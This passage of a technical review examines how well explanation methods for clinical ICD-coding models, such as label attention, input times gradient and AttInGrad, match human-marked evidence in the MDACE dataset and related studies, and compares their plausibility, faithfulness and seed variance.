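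These coders marked *sufficient* evidence, so they could stop once they had enough to justify a code. If a summary mentions hypertension four times, they might mark only one mention, and a model that highlights a different one gets no credit. For 52 of the stays, a separate team coded doctors' fees and tried to mark *complete* evidence. They marked an average of 107 phrases per stay, compared with 13 for the inpatient team, but they also assigned nearly three times as many codes.

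To check consistency, two coders in each team independently marked the same three charts. Krippendorff's *α*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the other. Part of this disagreement came from coders marking the same evidence in different places. After the coders discussed their differences and a supervisor settled the rest, *α* rose to 0.97 and 0.96. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which uses MDACE to test a coding system built from language models, quotes these later figures. They show that coders can settle on a common answer, but the initial figures better indicate how closely one coder's marks would match another's.

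The marks also contain errors. Coders sometimes highlighted only "effusions" where Cheng and colleagues thought "bilateral pleural effusions" was correct. A perfect score on this dataset would therefore be unrealistic and not entirely desirable.

### Training attention to match the marks

Cheng and colleagues used the new dataset to test a convolutional model with label attention. They counted a token as highlighted if its weight for a code was above a threshold, which they chose on separate summaries. They also trained a second version with an extra term in the loss:

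loss = coding loss + *λ* × difference between attention weights and marked evidence

The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another. The table compares the two versions on discharge summaries, averaged over three training runs:

| What has to match (F1) | Ordinary attention | Attention trained on marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, in the marked place | 36.2 | 43.0 |
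| Tokens, anywhere in the text | 47.7 | 56.8 |
| Whole phrases, in the marked place | 25.3 | 27.8 |
| Whole phrases, anywhere in the text | 34.9 | 39.2 |

Training on evidence from 181 charts was enough to make the weights considerably more plausible, and it hardly changed the accuracy of the codes. The match with the coders' evidence improved much less for whole phrases than for tokens. In a sample of 50 outputs, the trained model found 30 of 33 one-token phrases exactly but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For example, it highlighted only "peptic" where the coder had marked "peptic ulcer disease".

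CAML did worse, with an average token F1 of 21.4. Its standard deviation was 12.0, because one of the three runs was far better than the others. Three runs are too few to explain such a difference, but a larger experiment with a transformer showed the same instability.

### Ten runs of a modified PLM-ICD

Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, compared attention with other explanation methods and tested faithfulness as well as plausibility. They used PLM-ICD's encoder, but its label attention sometimes made training crash, so they replaced it with a calculation closer to the transformer's own:

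*k*ⱼ = *h*ⱼ*B*, *v*ⱼ = *h*ⱼ*C*

*a*ⱼ = softmax(*q* · *k*ⱼ)

*p* = sigmoid(LN(Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ) · *w*)

Here *q* is a learned query for the code and LN is layer normalisation. All codes share the matrices *B* and *C* and the vector *w*. Only the query differs, so two codes with identical attention weights on a note would get identical probabilities. Attention is therefore essential to this model's predictions, but its heat maps may still highlight the wrong words.

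One of the alternatives to attention was input times gradient, which multiplies a token's starting vector by the gradient of the code's output and takes the length of the result. Edin and colleagues noticed that this method and attention often failed on different examples, so they multiplied the two scores and called the product AttInGrad:

score of token *t* = *a*ₜ × ‖*x*ₜ ⊙ ∂*y*/∂*x*ₜ‖

They trained each version of the model with ten seeds and tested the explanations on 61 discharge summaries from MDACE. In the table, F1 measures agreement with the marked tokens, with its standard deviation across seeds in brackets. "Nothing highlighted" is the share of cases in which no token passed the threshold. The last two columns give comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better), here as proportions of the original prediction, averaged over different numbers of top-ranked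 tokens up to 100.

| Training and method | F1 | Nothing highlighted | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only: attention | 36.6 (5.3) | 21.1% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Codes only: input times gradient | 31.6 (1.2) | 9.5% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Codes only: AttInGrad | 41.5 (3.2) | 3.0% | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Codes only: attention rollout | 3.1 (0.2) | 0.0% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Codes and marked evidence: attention | 42.2 (3.7) | 13.5% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
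| Codes and marked evidence: AttInGrad | 43.0 (1.9) | 1.2% | 0.86 | 0.34 |

Attention did much better than random highlighting, which had an F1 of 0.4 and a comprehensiveness of 0.03. It also agreed with the coders better than input times gradient did, though neither of these two methods is clearly more faithful than the other. Removing the top tokens lowered the predictions more with attention. But when only the top tokens remained, the prediction fell by 29% with attention and 17% with input times gradient, so attention more often left out words the prediction depended on.

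AttInGrad came close to the model trained on marked evidence, although it was applied to a model trained only on codes. Edin and colleagues used marked summaries to set AttInGrad's threshold, but the results were also close without a threshold. The five highest-scoring tokens for each code included 44.9% of the marked tokens with AttInGrad and 45.3% with the attention trained on marked evidence. Edin and colleagues also tried training methods that discourage a model from relying on irrelevant words. The best of these raised AttInGrad's F1 only from 41.5 to 41.9, well within the variation between seeds.

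All these F1 scores include codes that the model failed to predict. Attention had an F1 of 39.6 for codes the model predicted and 27.7 for codes it missed. A coder using the software would see highlights only for predicted codes, so the overall score somewhat understates how well the highlights would match the evidence for correct suggestions.

Edin and colleagues suspect that training on marked evidence mainly corrects the attention weights and changes little about how the model uses the text. If the training had taught the model to rely on more relevant words, gradient-based explanations should have improved too, but the score for input times gradient rose only from 31.6 to 32.0.

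Sufficiency for attention was worse in the model trained on marked evidence, at 0.42 compared with 0.29. It also worsened for input times gradient, from 0.17 to 0.26, so the training may have made the model perform less well when text is missing, rather than made attention less faithful. Edin and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper against using a similar deletion score to compare different models, and their warning applies here.

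### Weights on punctuation

The F1 score of attention varied more than four times as much between seeds as the F1 score of input times gradient. Edin and colleagues often found punctuation and formatting marks, such as brackets, asterisks and line breaks, among the tokens with the largest attention weights. Tokens without letters or digits made up 32.2% of the tokens in the test summaries but only 5.8% of those in the marked evidence.

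The ten runs differed widely in how many such tokens were among the top five for each code. Runs with more of them had lower F1, and the correlation was strong for both attention and AttInGrad (between about −0.7 and −0.9). For input times gradient, the correlation was weaker and the runs varied much less.

Edin and colleagues then set the scores of all these tokens to zero. Attention's F1 rose from 36.5 (36.6 elsewhere in the paper) to 40.2, while AttInGrad's rose from 41.5 to 42.4. The gap shrank from 5.0 points to 2.2, so removing punctuation accounts for much, but not all, of AttInGrad's advantage.

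An invented example shows how the product works. Suppose a model assigns a code for a heart valve infection, and three tokens have these scores:

| Token | Attention weight | Input times gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| endocarditis | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| comma | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| bacteremia | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.008 |

The comma has the largest attention weight, but changing the comma itself hardly affects the output, so its product is small. AttInGrad therefore ranks "endocarditis" first. But it also gives "bacteremia" a low score because the label attention puts little weight on its position, even though the output is sensitive to that word. This may be why AttInGrad's sufficiency was slightly worse than that of input times gradient alone.

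Edin and colleagues propose that a comma can get a large weight because the encoder stores information about the surrounding text at that position, and the label attention collects it from there. The training loss depends only on the predicted codes, not on where the encoder stores this information. One training run might store it at "endocarditis" and another at the comma after it. Both models could predict the code equally well, but only the first would have a heat map that highlights the relevant word.

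This is a hypothesis, and the experiments do not rule out others. Some of the tokens could be attention sinks, which receive large weights but pass on little information. Zeroing a token's score in the explanation cannot distinguish the two possibilities, because it leaves the model unchanged. Masking the comma in the input cannot distinguish them either, because the encoder can still store information at the masked position. A more direct test would set the value *v*ⱼ at the comma's position to zero before the weighted sum. The probability of the code should fall if the comma holds medical information, but barely change if it is a sink.

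The storage hypothesis would reconcile two seemingly contradictory results. The weights could correctly describe where the label attention gets its information, while the heat map could still mislead a coder about which words supplied it. Rollout should in principle correct for this, but it did badly here, with an F1 of 3.1. Edin and colleagues suggest trying newer methods that measure vectors through all the layers, such as GlobEnc and DecompX.

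Methods that repeatedly remove words are slower and may not match the coders' evidence any better. In a single run, one such method, LIME, had an F1 of 36.1, compared with 38.3 for attention and 39.9 for AttInGrad. LIME took about 45 minutes to explain one summary.

### Two studies with opposite impressions

In 2025, two studies gave very different pictures of how well a coding model's highlights match human evidence. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, found at least one correct token in about 80% of cases. Li and colleagues found that the attention weights of coding models almost never matched a whole marked phrase, and they concluded that these highlights do not align with human explanations. The studies differ in nearly every respect:

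| | Beckh and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Edin and colleagues' version, with a well-performing seed | Original PLM-ICD, with one fixed seed |
| Highlighted tokens | AttInGrad scores above a tuned threshold | The 200 largest attention weights for each code |
| Human evidence | MDACE: about 2 tokens per phrase | New dataset: about 5 tokens per phrase |
| Main measure | At least one token correct | F1 for tokens and for whole phrases |
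| Result | About 80% of cases | 4.3 for tokens, 0.5 for whole phrases |

The 80% figure is for a model trained on marked evidence, and Beckh and colleagues chose its seed for the quality of its explanations. In Edin and colleagues' nearest equivalent, averaged over all ten seeds, AttInGrad found at least one token in 64% of the marked phrases. Part of the difference may come from the unit of comparison, because Beckh and colleagues judge all the phrases for a code together and require only one correct token among them.

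A model's score depends heavily on the measure. Suppose coders marked "peptic ulcer disease" as evidence. A model that highlights only "peptic" succeeds by Beckh and colleagues' measure. Its token F1 is 50, because it found one of the three tokens and highlighted nothing else, and its score for whole phrases is 0. A model that highlights 200 tokens, including all three correct ones, also succeeds by Beckh and colleagues' measure, but its token F1 is only 3.

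Li and colleagues' choice of 200 tokens therefore made a high F1 score impossible. On the 64 summaries in their main comparison, PLM-ICD highlighted 173,633 tokens, while the annotators marked 12,517. Even if the highlights had included every marked token, F1 would have been only 13.4. In a version with the 50 most common codes, selecting 50 tokens instead of 200 raised token F1 from 2.8 to 9.5.

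The number of tokens explains only part of the difference. Even with 200 tokens for each code, PLM-ICD found only 32% of the marked ones, while attention in Edin and colleagues' experiment found 38% with far fewer highlights. The human evidence probably explains some of the difference too. Li and colleagues' two annotators, who had degrees in medicine, marked repeated mentions, drugs and sometimes whole sentences across 150 summaries. An attention map that concentrates on one clear mention of a disease would miss most of that evidence, even if a coder needs only one mention.

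Low agreement between annotators also limits how well any method could score on this dataset. When the second annotator marked some of the codes in 13 summaries, F1 between the two annotators was 53 for tokens and 32 for whole phrases.

MDACE has a different weakness. Its coders assigned codes from scratch, and their codes often differed from the hospital's original ones, on which the models had trained. Li and colleagues found that 78% of PLM-ICD's eight most confident codes matched the original codes, but only 55% matched MDACE's. A comparison with MDACE therefore often requires evidence for codes that the model had little reason to predict. Li and colleagues' annotators instead started from the hospital's codes, and found no support in the summary for some of them.

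Neither headline result is a fair measure of raw attention. Beckh and colleagues did not test raw attention, and their measure does not penalise a map for highlighting too much. Li and colleagues tested it with so many tokens that even an ideal ranking would have looked poor. The figure of 36.6 from Edin and colleagues lies between the two and is the most informative of the three, because it comes from ten seeds and a threshold chosen to suit the method.

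Some errors are also less serious than they look. Beckh and colleagues read the highlights that did not overlap the marked evidence and judged that about half had the same meaning as the evidence, usually because the words were the same or nearly the same. They did not consider the context, so some of these matches may be wrong. In other cases the model highlighted a drug as well as the disease, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles". A coder might reject a drug as evidence because doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. But the model may still have used the drug, and removing it from the highlights would then make the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

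### Evidence from a second model

Li and colleagues got much better agreement by asking a language model to find the evidence. They gave Gemini 2 Flash the summary, a code and the code's description, and asked it to copy out the relevant phrases. The table compares the results on the same 64 summaries:

| Source of the highlights | Tokens (F1) | Whole phrases (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD attention, 200 tokens | 4.3 | 0.5 |
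| Program that links disease names to codes | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 27.8 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 30.1 | 21.6 |

A few examples of human marking helped further, raising Gemini's token F1 for high blood pressure from 27.0 to 53.8. The table exaggerates the difference between Gemini and PLM-ICD because only Gemini could vary the number of tokens it highlighted. But even with 50 tokens per code, attention remained far behind.

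Gemini's phrases explain why a code fits a note, but Gemini had no information about how PLM-ICD reached its prediction. If PLM-ICD assigned the code for long-term use of anticoagulants because of a clinic's letterhead, Gemini would probably still highlight "warfarin". It would also give the same phrases for two coding models that used different evidence.

A second model's explanation can still be faithful if both models rely on the same words. Researchers can test this by removing Gemini's phrases from the note and running PLM-ICD again. If the code's probability falls sharply, and falls much less when the same number of other words is removed, PLM-ICD depended on those phrases. Li and colleagues ran deletion tests only on the attention highlights. Keeping just the top 200 tokens, which were only 11–16% of the text, lowered PLM-ICD's precision by 10% with the 50 most common codes and by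 25% with the full set. Highlights that matched the human evidence poorly therefore contained most of what the model needed. Other tokens may contain it too, because removing the highlights reduced PLM-ICD's performance less than that of a similar model with a recurrent encoder.

How much faithfulness matters depends on the coder's task. To approve a bill, a coder needs to know whether the note supports the code, and Gemini's phrases could help with that even if they don't explain PLM-ICD's predictions. The greater risk is that the code is wrong and Gemini still finds convincing support for it. Li and colleagues' results do not show how often this would happen, because they prompted Gemini for phrases related to a given code and tested it on codes from the hospital's records. An audit of the coding model itself would require faithful explanations.

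Li and colleagues also used Gemini's phrases to train coding models. Adding the phrases to PLM-ICD's training loss, much as Cheng and colleagues had done with human marks, raised the model's token F1 only from 9.5 to 10.6. Li and colleagues got better results by training a transformer to label phrases directly with codes, so that it assigns a code by marking the text that supports it. Its F1 for whole phrases was 26.5, higher than Gemini's 18.2 on the same task.

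This design ties the highlighted phrase to the prediction more closely than a heat map does, because the model cannot assign a code without marking a phrase. It does not explain why the model marked that phrase, since the encoder may have used the surrounding words. The model was also less accurate than a PLM-ICD model trained for comparison. Its overall F1 for the codes was almost the same (67.8 against 68.2), but its average F1 over codes, which gives rare codes as much weight as common ones, was 53.5 instead of 61.1.
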